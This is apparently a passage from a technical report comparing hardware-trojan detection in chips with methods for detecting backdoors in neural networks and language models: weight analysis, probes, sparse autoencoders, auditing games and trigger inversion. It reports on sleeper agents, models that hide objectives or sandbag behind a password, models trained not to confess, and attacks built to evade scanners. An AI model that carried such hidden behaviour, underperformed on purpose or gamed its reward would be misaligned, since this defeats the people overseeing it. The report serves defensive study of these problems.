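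This small network also ignores the order of the layers, because SRI wanted it to work on models with different structures. Ignoring order has another advantage. Suppose a detector computes a quadratic function of N numbers. In general this takes N² + N + 1 coefficients, which is over a million for 1,000 numbers. But if reordering the numbers must not change the result, all the numbers have to share one coefficient, all their squares another, and so on, which leaves

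g = a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)².

This has four coefficients for any N. A detector with few coefficients can learn from fewer examples, which helps because most TrojAI rounds provided only tens or hundreds of labelled models.

SRI's detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.77 in a round of mixed language tasks, 0.88 for models that locate objects in pictures, 0.68 for image classifiers, 0.67 for detectors of malicious PDF files and 0.98 for agents that navigate a small game world. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that it often trailed the leading methods, perhaps because the histograms discard too much information. When SRI replaced the histograms with a network that took the weights directly as input, still ignoring their order, the score for the PDF models rose from 0.67 to 0.80. But the network needed so much memory that the team tried it only on those models, which are very small.

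Model size is a problem for weight analysis in general. Another team kept the task and trigger type fixed and found that its detector's accuracy fell as the models grew. A large model doing a simple task has many weights it hardly needs, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes to many of them. Reese and colleagues caution that the exact relationship between size and accuracy is uncertain, because larger models also give the detector more statistics to learn from, which makes overfitting more likely. Different model designs also aren't strictly comparable. They still conclude that a backdoor's traces become statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

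Weight analysis is fast once the detector is trained, so it suits screening large collections. However, it gives only the probability of a backdoor, not a trigger that would demonstrate one. Attackers can also adjust a model's weights to look normal. Most users run copies whose weights have been rounded, or quantized, which can hide the traces of a backdoor or produce similar traces in a clean model.

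### Models with and without a common parent

A third TrojAI detector was linear. It multiplied selected weights by fixed coefficients and added the results. The team often subtracted the weights of a clean reference model first, so that the detector used only the differences between each model and the reference. Without the reference, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round, but it stayed the same for game-playing agents. In a later object-detection round, the detector did little better than guessing with or without the reference, although another team's method reached 0.93.

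The team also sorted the weights within each block by size, which removes any information about their order. They compared the results on models trained from random weights with those on models fine-tuned from existing ones.

| Models tested | Starting weights | ROC-AUC, original order | ROC-AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Ten kinds of object, ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
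| Traffic signs, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | existing model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | existing model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the neurons helped greatly when the models were trained from different random starting weights, because neurons in the same position did different things in each model. When the models had a common parent, fine-tuning had left the neurons in place, so sorting threw away useful information. The scores for models with random starting weights come from small test sets of about 25 models each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large. Fine-tuned models are like chips from one factory in this respect. Reese and colleagues agree that a clean parent makes detection much easier. The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly to make the problem harder.

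A user who has no clean parent model can compare parts of the suspect model with each other, as some engineers do with regions of a chip. An image classifier's final layer has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the model assign any picture to one class, that class's row must respond to both the trigger and ordinary pictures of the class, and its weights often add up to much more than those of other rows. A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego applied a standard statistical test for a single outlier to these sums. The test needs no other model, although a collection of clean and poisoned models helps to set the threshold. It is aimed at backdoors that work on pictures of every class, but many of TrojAI's triggers affected only one class.

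Another option is to make a reference by distillation. Reese and colleagues describe a defence for image models in which a new student model is trained to learn from the suspect one. The defence assumes that the student will pick up ordinary visual knowledge but not the backdoor. A user could then compare the two models. Experiments by De Muri and colleagues give this assumption some support for ordinary backdoors, but not for ones designed to survive distillation.

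### Detectors outside the round they were built for

A chip fingerprint works for only one type of chip, as expected, but the buyer of a model would like a detector that works on models its developers never saw. The evaluators tested for this by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. These detectors used various methods, not only weight analysis. Several did well in their own round and poorly in the others. One team's entries for the second of these rounds did well there but poorly on the first and third. Another team's entries became more general over time, and its detectors for the last round also did well on the first and reasonably well on the second.

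Within a round, some detectors scored very well on the labelled models given to teams and much worse on the secret ones, which is ordinary overfitting. But scores on the test set weren't much better than on the third, held-back set, so the teams don't seem to have overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions. The evaluators found that methods transferred only to a limited extent between different kinds of AI, and adapting one from images to language took substantial extra work.

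Some evidence from smaller models is more encouraging. Experiments with the linear detector used 400 classifiers for pictures of clothing, with two simple designs and two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. With sorted weights, training the detector on 20 models was enough for an ROC-AUC above 0.95, and the score reached 0.99 even when the detector was trained on one trigger and tested on the other. However, attackers can choose from far more than two triggers, and people checking a model rarely have 20 labelled copies of it.

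Most of TrojAI's backdoors worked nearly every time, but the evaluators also tested some that worked less often. Four detectors that had scored 1.0 on language models with reliable triggers varied widely on 12 models with less reliable ones, and the worst score was close to chance. With so few models, ranking a single poisoned one below every clean one lowers the score by 0.08, so these results suggest a weakness but don't measure it precisely. In an earlier question-answering round, the median fall in score was less than 0.05. An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who gets several attempts. A trigger that works 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

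### Why models vary more than chips

Chips from one production line share a layout that fixes where every transistor goes, and the factory's errors are small deviations from it. The factory makes thousands of copies, so a tester can measure how large those deviations are. Training has no such target for the weights and can stop at any set that performs well. There are enormously many such sets, even if networks that differ only in the order of their neurons are counted once. Which one a run reaches depends on the random starting weights, the order of the data and, as Jia and colleagues found, even rounding in the hardware.

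Developers also deliberately vary the data, design and training settings of their models, and no statistical model of past runs can predict what the next developer will choose. Unusual weights may therefore come from a backdoor or from a new training recipe. An unusual chip has fewer innocent explanations, because nobody at the factory was supposed to change the layout.

Large models are hard to compare because there are so few of them. A developer may train a given language model from scratch only once, so there is no batch from which to learn what is normal. TrojAI could train 1,000 small image classifiers for its first round's public set, but one of its language-model rounds offered 12 models to learn from and another 11, all fine-tuned from existing models to save computing power. For language models, the closest equivalent to a batch of chips is a set of models fine-tuned from the same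 parent. A user who has the parent can subtract its weights and examine the difference, but a backdoor that was already in the parent cancels out, just as a trojan in a chip's design goes undetected because the reference chip contains it too.

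## Inspecting the gates of a circuit and the internals of a network

Comparing a chip with clean ones can't reveal a trojan that was already in the design. But the buyer of a design block often has the design file, which describes every gate and wire. Nobody can check a million gates by eye, so researchers have looked for a property of trojans that a program can detect.

A hardware trojan's trigger must be rare, or ordinary testing would set it off, so the circuitry behind it usually has almost no effect. A program can search for such circuitry without knowing the trigger or what the payload does. Researchers have since tried similar searches on neural networks, with much less success.

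### Logic that has no effect during testing

Engineers already measure code coverage, the share of a design's lines that their tests have run, and a line that no test runs looks suspicious. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, use a tiny circuit to show how easily an attacker can get around this. It has two control bits, c₀ and c₁, a correct signal called Good and a malicious one called Attack:

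X = Good if c₀ = 0, otherwise Attack

Y = Good if c₁ = 0, otherwise Attack

Out = X if c₀ = 0, otherwise Y

The attack reaches the output only when both control bits are 1. Tests with the bits set to 00, 01 and 10 together run every line of the code and every alternative within each line, and the output is correct each time.

The method that Hicks and colleagues propose, unused circuit identification (UCI), examines pairs of signals instead of lines. A program lists every pair in which data can flow from one signal to the other, directly or through other logic. It then simulates the design on the engineers' usual tests and crosses off a pair as soon as the two signals differ. If a pair survives all the tests, the logic between its two signals has never changed anything, and a plain wire would have done just as well. The small circuit starts with eight pairs:

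| Control bits | X | Y | Out | Pairs crossed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Good | Good | Good | Attack–X, Attack–Y, Attack–Out |
| 01 | Good | Attack | Good | Good–Y, Y–Out |
| 10 | Attack | Good | Good | Good–X, X–Out |

Only Good–Out is left. The output has always equalled Good, so the logic in between is either superfluous or waiting for something.

Hicks and colleagues tried UCI on the core of a processor design called Leon3, to which they had added three trojans. One gave an ordinary program the operating system's privileges after a secret sequence of instructions. Another let an attacker read and write any part of memory. The third was the trigger of an attack that runs hidden code when a certain value is stored. For the trojan that granted privileges, UCI began with 3,046 pairs. The processor's own test suite reduced them to 103, an official set of compatibility tests then reduced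 them to 87, and five extra tests left 39. One of those belonged to the trojan, and the other 38 were false alarms. UCI also caught the other two trojans, again with 38 false alarms each.

They could tolerate those false alarms because their system, BlueChip, disconnects all the flagged logic and uses software to do that logic's work in the rare cases when the processor needs it. An engineer could also manage to examine 39 pairs by hand, although a full chip has far more logic than this one core.

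UCI depends heavily on the tests. Good tests remove false alarms by exercising more of the legitimate logic, but an attacker who can add tests could include one that accepts a wrong result. The payload could also change an output that no test checks. Hicks and colleagues consider both attacks hard to carry out, because engineers can verify test results independently and may notice a payload that runs during testing.

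### Measuring how much each input matters

FANCI, which Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan published in 2013, doesn't use the engineers' tests at all. It calculates from the gates how often each input to a piece of logic can change the output. This share is called the control value:

control value of a = share of rows in the truth table where flipping a changes the output.

A comparator is a circuit that checks whether its inputs equal a fixed value, which makes it the natural way to build a trigger. Take one that outputs 1 only when its inputs a, b and c are 1, 0 and 1. To find the control value of a, go through the four combinations of b and c and flip a in each:

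| b | c | Output if a = 0 | Output if a = 1 | Does a matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

Changing input a changes the output in one case out of four, when b and c already match the values the comparator checks for, so a has a control value of 0.25, as do b and c. In a comparator with n inputs, each has a control value of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 10⁻¹⁹ for 64 inputs. Inputs to ordinary logic usually have much higher values. When a circuit adds two bits, flipping either one always changes the last digit of the sum, so each has a control value of 1. When a switch selects one of two signals, each signal has a control value of 0.5.

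A truth table for 64 inputs has far too many rows to fill in, so FANCI estimates control values from a random sample of rows. Random sampling does little to rule out a rare trigger in black-box testing, but it works well here because FANCI looks for wires that rarely affect the output. If flipping a wire changes nothing in 10,000 random rows, its control value is very low.

The program combines the control values of all the wires that feed into an output, for instance by averaging them. It also measures how close the output is to constant, which helps to find payloads. An engineer sets a threshold and examines whatever it flags. According to *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), a survey, a low threshold can miss trojans and a high one flags a lot of harmless logic. Some false alarms are unavoidable because legitimate circuits also contain parts that rarely affect the output,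 such as those that handle an unusual error.

FANCI's developers let outsiders attack it in a 2013 contest, which Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*. Research groups from several continents submitted circuits, each with one backdoor, and could design the whole circuit themselves. The defenders had about three days to run FANCI and spent roughly an hour per design examining the results. They found every backdoor with a rare trigger, including one that required a 66-bit code, but only a few of the backdoors that were often active, such as one that the chip's reset signal turned on. Circuits that split their logic between many storage cells were also difficult, because the prototype mostly stopped its analysis at each cell.

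Ordinary testing has a good chance of catching the frequently active backdoors that FANCI misses, so Waksman and colleagues recommend using the two together. An attacker can make the trigger rarer to escape the tests, but this lowers the control values that FANCI checks. Raising those values makes the trigger easier to hit by accident. Researchers later designed circuits to pass such checks. The 2018 survey cites trojans that UCI misses and others, from a project called DeTrust, whose gates FANCI classes as harmless.

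If an engineer runs FANCI, finds an innocent explanation for everything it flags and tests the design thoroughly, they have good evidence that the digital logic FANCI can analyze contains no rare triggers. They don't have to guess any specific trigger to get this evidence, but only a formal proof about the circuit would make them certain. The evidence doesn't cover triggers that depend on temperature or other physical conditions, or anything a factory adds after the inspection.

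### Quiet neurons

The nearest equivalent for neural networks is fine-pruning, a defence from 2018. Each neuron in a network combines its inputs into one number, its activation, and passes that on. The defender runs the suspect model on clean data and removes the neurons that stay close to zero, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. A little more training on clean data then restores any lost accuracy. Childress and colleagues write that pruning can disable simple backdoors that follow a single path through the network, but not more distributed ones.

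Chip designers usually give each wire one function, so the logic for a trigger needs its own wires. Neurons in a network get their functions from training, which adjusts all of them together, and in language models a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features of the text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Two neurons are enough to show the consequence. Suppose their activations are a and b, with a = 1 and b = 0 on legal text, and a = 0 and b = 1 on recipes. The trigger makes both equal to 1, and the model produces the payload whenever

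a + b − 1.5 > 0.

The left side is −0.5 for legal text, −0.5 for recipes and 0.5 for the trigger. Both neurons are busy on clean data, so fine-pruning would leave them alone, and removing either would damage the model's handling of law or cookery. There is no third neuron that exists only for the backdoor. (In a model this small, a bakery's lease might set off the payload by accident. Large models have thousands of neurons in each layer, which leaves room for combinations that ordinary text hardly ever produces.)

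UCI and FANCI are both hard to apply to networks for the same reason. Signals in a circuit are either 0 or 1, so an inspector can say that a piece of logic never changed one. In a network, nearly every weight slightly changes nearly every output, and no part is strictly unused. An inspector who ignored effects below some threshold could miss a backdoor spread over many weights.

### Linear probes

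Even when no single neuron reveals the trigger, a combination of neurons may. At each layer, a language model represents every token of its input as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed coefficients, w, and adds up the results, and a high total counts as a detection. One simple way to choose the coefficients is to subtract one average from another:

w = (average h on inputs with the trigger) − (average h on clean inputs).

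In the model with two neurons, the average activation is (1, 1) with the trigger and (0.5, 0.5) on an equal mix of legal text and recipes, so w = (0.5, 0.5). The probe gives 1 for the trigger and 0.5 for either kind of clean text, so it separates triggered text from clean text perfectly, which neither neuron could do alone.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple classifiers of this kind could accurately detect when a sleeper agent was following its hidden policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't normally have. This objection applies to someone checking a model before using it, but it is weaker for an operator who runs a probe continuously, because the attacker must eventually send the trigger.

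Reese and colleagues report a larger TrojAI experiment on 40 language models, some with several backdoors. Each backdoor had one fixed phrase as its trigger and another as its payload. For each backdoor, the researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in an ordinary question, cut off the text after it and recorded the internal activity at the last token. They counted the backdoor as active if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens. They then computed a probe for the input and for each of the 32 layers, and tested each one on questions it hadn't been trained on.

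The average ROC-AUC for the best layer in each case was 0.935, and the median was 0.993. Most of the signal had appeared by the fourth layer and persisted in later layers. A probe might have been detecting only the last word of the trigger, so the researchers repeated the experiment with clean questions that ended in that word but lacked the rest of the phrase. Probes on the raw input then did no better than guessing, as expected, while the best scores from later layers hardly changed. So the probes on later layers were detecting something the network had computed from the whole phrase.

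How well the probes worked depended mostly on where the payload had appeared in the poisoned training examples. The average best score was 0.998 when the payload always came directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. This is probably because a model trained in the first way must prepare the payload at the token where the researchers took their reading, whereas the other kind can prepare it later. Within each group, the attack success rate was only moderately or weakly related to the probe's score, although it had also seemed important at first.

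**Every probe behind these high scores was trained on examples containing the known trigger.** The experiment shows that the network contains information about an active backdoor, which is easy to read if one knows which combination of neurons to look at. An inspector who already has the trigger hardly needs a probe to show that the model is compromised. Without the trigger, the inspector has no average to subtract from, and a layer with thousands of neurons has too many combinations to try them all. Triggers also leave traces in a model's attention, which governs how much each token draws on the others, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use those traces to help reconstruct unknown triggers.

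### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding meaningful combinations of neurons without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity, h, as a much longer list of numbers, f, most of them zero, and then to recover h from that list:

f = max(0, Eh + c) and ĥ = Df.

Training sets E, c and D so as to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σfᵢ.

The squared distance penalises inaccurate recovery. The sum penalises the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry in f is called a feature, and the corresponding column of D gives the combination of neurons it stands for. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the text that activates it. Ideally one feature responds to legal text, another to recipes and a third to the trigger, even if individual neurons respond to several of these.

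Reese and colleagues tested whether such a feature exists, using two models that answer questions about a passage of text. One model was clean, and the other had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers in each model. Many features seemed to make sense. In the clean model, for example, one responded to words for quantities and another to words about music and other media.

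They then collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing the equally common but harmless word "talkative", and a random sample. Passages with a playful tone might also differ from others in subject matter, so the researchers recorded features only at neutral words such as years and city names. They measured the overlap between two sets of features by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. For instance, if two kinds of passage each activate 50 features and share 40, the overlap is 40/60, or 0.67.

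If the backdoor had a feature of its own, "playfully" should have reduced the overlap with ordinary passages more in the poisoned model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have. In several layers the overlap was lower in the poisoned model, but it was also lower when the researchers compared harmless passages with one another, so the trigger wasn't the cause. They couldn't conclude either that the autoencoders had found a feature for the backdoor or that autoencoders are unable to find one.

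With only one model of each kind, the experiment had little chance of settling the matter, because two models and their autoencoders can differ for many reasons. A more basic difficulty is that an autoencoder learns features that help reconstruct the model's activity on the autoencoder's training text. "Playfully" occurs in ordinary English, but an attacker's random string may never occur in that text, and then training doesn't push the autoencoder to learn a feature for it. Inspectors who don't know the trigger can't easily add it to the text.

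### Auditing games

A tool that reveals something to researchers who already know the answer may be useless to someone who doesn't. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised a game in which four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send queries. The result is encouraging for inspectors with full access, but few people who download a model also get its training data.

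The investigators had a harder time in a game later that year, which involved sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. For some of the models, a password unlocked their real performance. The investigators failed to identify the sandbagging models from queries alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that they didn't try sparse autoencoders because training one for every model would have taken too long. They also had no access to the original models or the unlocked versions, and features from different models' autoencoders generally can't be compared. The researchers couldn't agree afterwards on whether sparse autoencoders would have helped.

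Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator in *AuditBench* and built 56 models for it to examine. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for each. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. All then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

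| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied pieces of raw text | queries | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation | queries | 53.2% |
| Continuing replies whose opening words are fixed | queries | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without the weights, but they required control over the raw text the model receives, which many online chat services don't allow. They also relied on a second AI model to generate a wide range of prompts, and were no better than chat when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

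Tools that use the weights helped only on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points, partly because misleading results distracted the investigator. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming tests, and the autoencoders identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. An engineer who finds a suspicious wire can trace the gates behind it to work out what sets it off, whereas an investigator who finds a suspicious feature has only a hint about what to ask the model next.

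One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and normal feedback to everyone else. The chat-only investigator rarely noticed this, and no tool that used the weights helped. But the model had in effect learned to write its own trigger from its training examples, so when the investigator had it write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

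Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models had narrow additional training, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions whether results from such models apply to behaviour that arises naturally. This matters less for planted backdoors, which attackers may well add through the same kind of training. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained, which is a greater concern because an attacker can choose the method that is hardest to audit. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

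These rates show roughly how much a clean audit should reduce suspicion. If a user starts with a 10 per cent suspicion and the investigator never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers it to about 4.5 per cent with the best tool, but only to 8 per cent at the success rate for the hardest models. These figures are probably too optimistic for a backdoor with a secret trigger, because several of the behaviours in the experiment, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversations with the model. More capable investigators may do better, but they will still have to find a trigger that the attacker chose so that nobody would come across it.

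## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Testers can see from a chip's design which signals seldom change, and can calculate from a model's weights how a small change to an input would affect the output. They can use this information to search for an unknown trigger, either by choosing inputs that are much more likely than random ones to set it off or by working backwards from a suspected payload to an input that produces it. If the search succeeds, they have a working trigger rather than just unusual weights or a suspicious feature.

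### Making rare signals coincide in a chip

The trigger of a hardware trojan often fires only when several signals inside the chip have unusual values at the same time. Simulating the clean design shows which signals are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, but not which of them an attacker has combined. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) estimates that a small circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals. Because the payload can act in many places, the circuit has about 100 billion possible trojans, which is too many to write a separate test for each.

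The method sets every rare signal to its rare value many times, so that the attacker's combination is likely to occur. A program simulates 100,000 random inputs and lists the signals that take one of their two values less than 20 per cent of the time. It ranks the inputs by how many of these signals they set to the rare value. Starting with the best input, it flips one bit at a time and keeps each flip that increases this number. It adds the improved input to the test set if the input sets the rare value on any signal that hasn't yet taken that value a target number of times. The program stops when every signal has reached the target, which was 1,000 in most of the experiments.

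A short calculation shows why repetition helps. Suppose a trigger needs q independent signals, whose rare values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. It takes about N/p₁ random tests to give the first signal its rare value N times. All q signals coincide in a share p₁p₂⋯p_q of those tests, so the expected number of times the trigger is met is

S = (N/p₁) × p₁p₂⋯p_q = N × p₂p₃⋯p_q.

If each probability is 0.1 and N is 1,000, the expected number of activations is about 100 for a two-signal trigger, 1 for a four-signal trigger and 0.0001 for an eight-signal trigger. MERO should do better because it picks inputs that set many rare signals at once, but each extra signal still makes the trigger much harder to activate.

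Chakraborty and colleagues simulated thousands of randomly chosen trojans in each of eight standard test circuits. The table gives the average share that each set of tests triggered and the share it detected. A triggered trojan goes undetected if its payload doesn't change anything the tester can observe.

| Tests | Two signals: triggered | Two signals: detected | Four signals: triggered | Four signals: detected |
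|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for manufacturing faults | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO, about 14,500 inputs on average | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO didn't outperform random inputs on every circuit. On one, it detected 90 per cent of the four-signal trojans and random inputs detected only 30 per cent, but on another, MERO detected 90 per cent and random inputs 98 per cent. MERO also did better on average against trojans that count how often a condition occurs. When the counter had 32 steps, it detected 88 per cent of them in the three circuits tested, compared with 78 per cent for random inputs.

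These results apply to triggers made from a few rare signals. Chakraborty and colleagues assumed that ordinary testing would catch triggers made from more common values, but it won't if the trigger uses enough signals. For example, a trigger could require particular values of 64 signals that are each 0 half the time and 1 the other half. None of these signals is rare, so MERO wouldn't list them, but random tests would almost never produce the right combination. A chip that passes MERO's tests may therefore still contain such a trigger. Even when the tests don't set off a trigger, they can make its circuitry more active, which may help a tester who is measuring the chip's power use.

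### Working backwards from an answer

Few signals in a neural network are simply on or off, but the network has gradients, which show how the loss changes with each weight. Training uses calculus to compute them, and the same calculation can show how the loss changes with each pixel of an input picture. In trigger inversion, the inspector keeps the weights fixed and uses the pixel gradients to adjust the input until the network gives a chosen answer.

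Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, built an early scanner of this kind for image classifiers. Suppose someone has trained a traffic-sign classifier to label any picture with a small white square as a speed limit. To make a clean classifier mistake every other sign for a speed limit, one would normally have to change much of each picture. In the tampered classifier, adding the square is enough. So the smallest change that works can't be larger than the square. If δₜ is the size of the smallest change that sends every picture to class t, and |T| is the size of a planted trigger for that class, then

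δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class i.

The first inequality holds whenever the planted trigger works on every picture. The second is an assumption that the attacker has chosen a small trigger and that the untampered classes need much larger changes.

To search for the smallest change, Wang and colleagues describe a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives the colour of each pixel, and a mask m, which gives the strength of the pattern there. A picture x then becomes

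x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

A pixel with a mask of 0 stays as it was, and one with a mask of 1 takes the pattern's colour. If the original brightness is 0.2, the pattern's is 0.8 and the mask is 0.5, the new brightness is 0.5. The scanner looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σₓ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ Σ m.

The first sum runs over a set of clean pictures, and its terms are large when the classifier f doesn't put the altered picture in class t. The second sum is the total size of the mask, and λ determines how strongly the search favours small masks.

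The scanner runs this search once for each class and checks whether any mask is abnormally small. In a tampered classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, the median mask size was 64.5, but the mask for class 33 was only 16.1. The scanner divides the gap by a measure of how much the sizes normally vary, here 13.2, which gives about 3.7. It treats anything above 2 as suspicious, so it flagged class 33. It also produced a candidate trigger that an inspector could add to new pictures to confirm the result.

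### What the search assumes about the trigger

This approach suits classifiers with few classes, because each class needs its own search. If the trigger may affect only one class, the scanner has to try every pair of original and target classes, which means 1,806 pairs for 43 classes. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI method, K-Arm, that cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent by concentrating on the classes whose masks were shrinking fastest. Models that locate objects in pictures are even harder to scan, because the trigger can affect any of many boxes. Some older scanners averaged 50 hours per model, 300 times TrojAI's limit, while a later one, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

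The search also depends on what the trigger looks like. The smallest mask may be a scatter of specks that looks nothing like the attacker's sticker, so a method called TopoTrigger favours patterns with few separate pieces. A photographic filter changes every pixel, so its mask is large. UNICORN handles such triggers by also searching for ways to transform the picture, such as changes to its frequencies. For models that take both a picture and a question, an attacker can require one trigger in each. Searching for both together raised the ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92. Each of these methods widens the search, but the inspector still has to decide which forms of trigger to allow for.

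An attacker can also make the search fail. Gradients lead towards a trigger only if inputs close to it already affect the model's output. Reese and colleagues report that this is usually true of tampered models, because their output changes slowly around the trigger. To test how much inversion relies on this, a TrojAI team built GRASP, an attack that makes the output change much more abruptly there. It evaded gradient-based scanners, and the backdoor remained as effective as before.

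### From pixels to words

The search can brighten a pixel in an image slightly and see whether that helps, but it can't change a word slightly because tokens are discrete. Two TrojAI methods for text classifiers get around this by temporarily allowing mixtures of words. PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a set of probabilities over the vocabulary and adjusts them by gradient. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words, so it doesn't need to recover the whole trigger phrase. On 3,839 models, about half of them with backdoors, it reached an ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

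A mixture can fool the model without corresponding to any real text. The second method, DBS, gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. It gives each token v a score z_v and a share

w_v = exp(z_v/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ),

where τ is called the temperature. With only two tokens, scored 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 73 and 27 per cent. A temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99 per cent. If the search starts at a low temperature, it tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't work, so DBS starts high and lowers the temperature as it goes.

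Both methods rely on the classifier having a short list of possible answers. A language model can write almost anything, so an inspector who doesn't know the payload can't work backward from it to the trigger. BAIT, from the same TrojAI team, searches for the payload instead. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to write "Click this link for more information". After "Click", a clean model could continue in many ways, but the tampered one gives "this" and then "link" unusually high probabilities, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and looks for a continuation to which the model nearly always assigns a high probability.

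In its developers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for a trigger and payload together. But BAIT works only if the payload is a fixed text, and it takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It also finds only a possible payload, not the trigger that would produce it.

### Making a language model reveal its training examples

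The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that sleeper agents memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. If a model can be made to write out those examples, the trigger should be in the output.

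The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, including the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with a message like those that followed this text in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, from always picking the most likely token to choosing quite randomly. For the hostile-sentence backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of the resulting texts, depending on the model family, and for the insecure-code backdoor it appeared in 42 to 51 per cent.

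In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard phrases and groups the remaining texts by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, DEPLO and EPLOY become DEPLOY. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

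The scanner then cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures what happens inside the model. Each piece x gets the score

L(x) = average over the prompts of (aA + bH + cD),

where a, b and c are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious.

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the piece, or how much they draw on it. In these sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens draw on one another but the prompt's tokens draw little on them, so A is low. This pattern may not hold for every kind of model. Reese and colleagues report nearly the opposite effect in BERT, an older type of language model, where triggers attracted attention from the rest of the text.

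H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. For one token, the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, but 0.17 if one has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each. A trigger that leads to a fixed sentence puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, so H falls. The full formula also has penalties for pieces that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

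D shows how far the model has moved from its usual answer. The scanner first records the S tokens b₁, b₂, … that the model writes without the piece, then computes

D = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each recorded token once the piece is there. If that probability is 0.5 throughout and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, D is −0.06. If it drops to 0.001, D is −0.60.

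In the last step, the scanner tests the ten pieces with the lowest scores. To look for a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A piece that makes the answers much more alike is a working trigger. For code, the scanner uses a program called CodeQL to count security flaws in the model's output with and without the piece.

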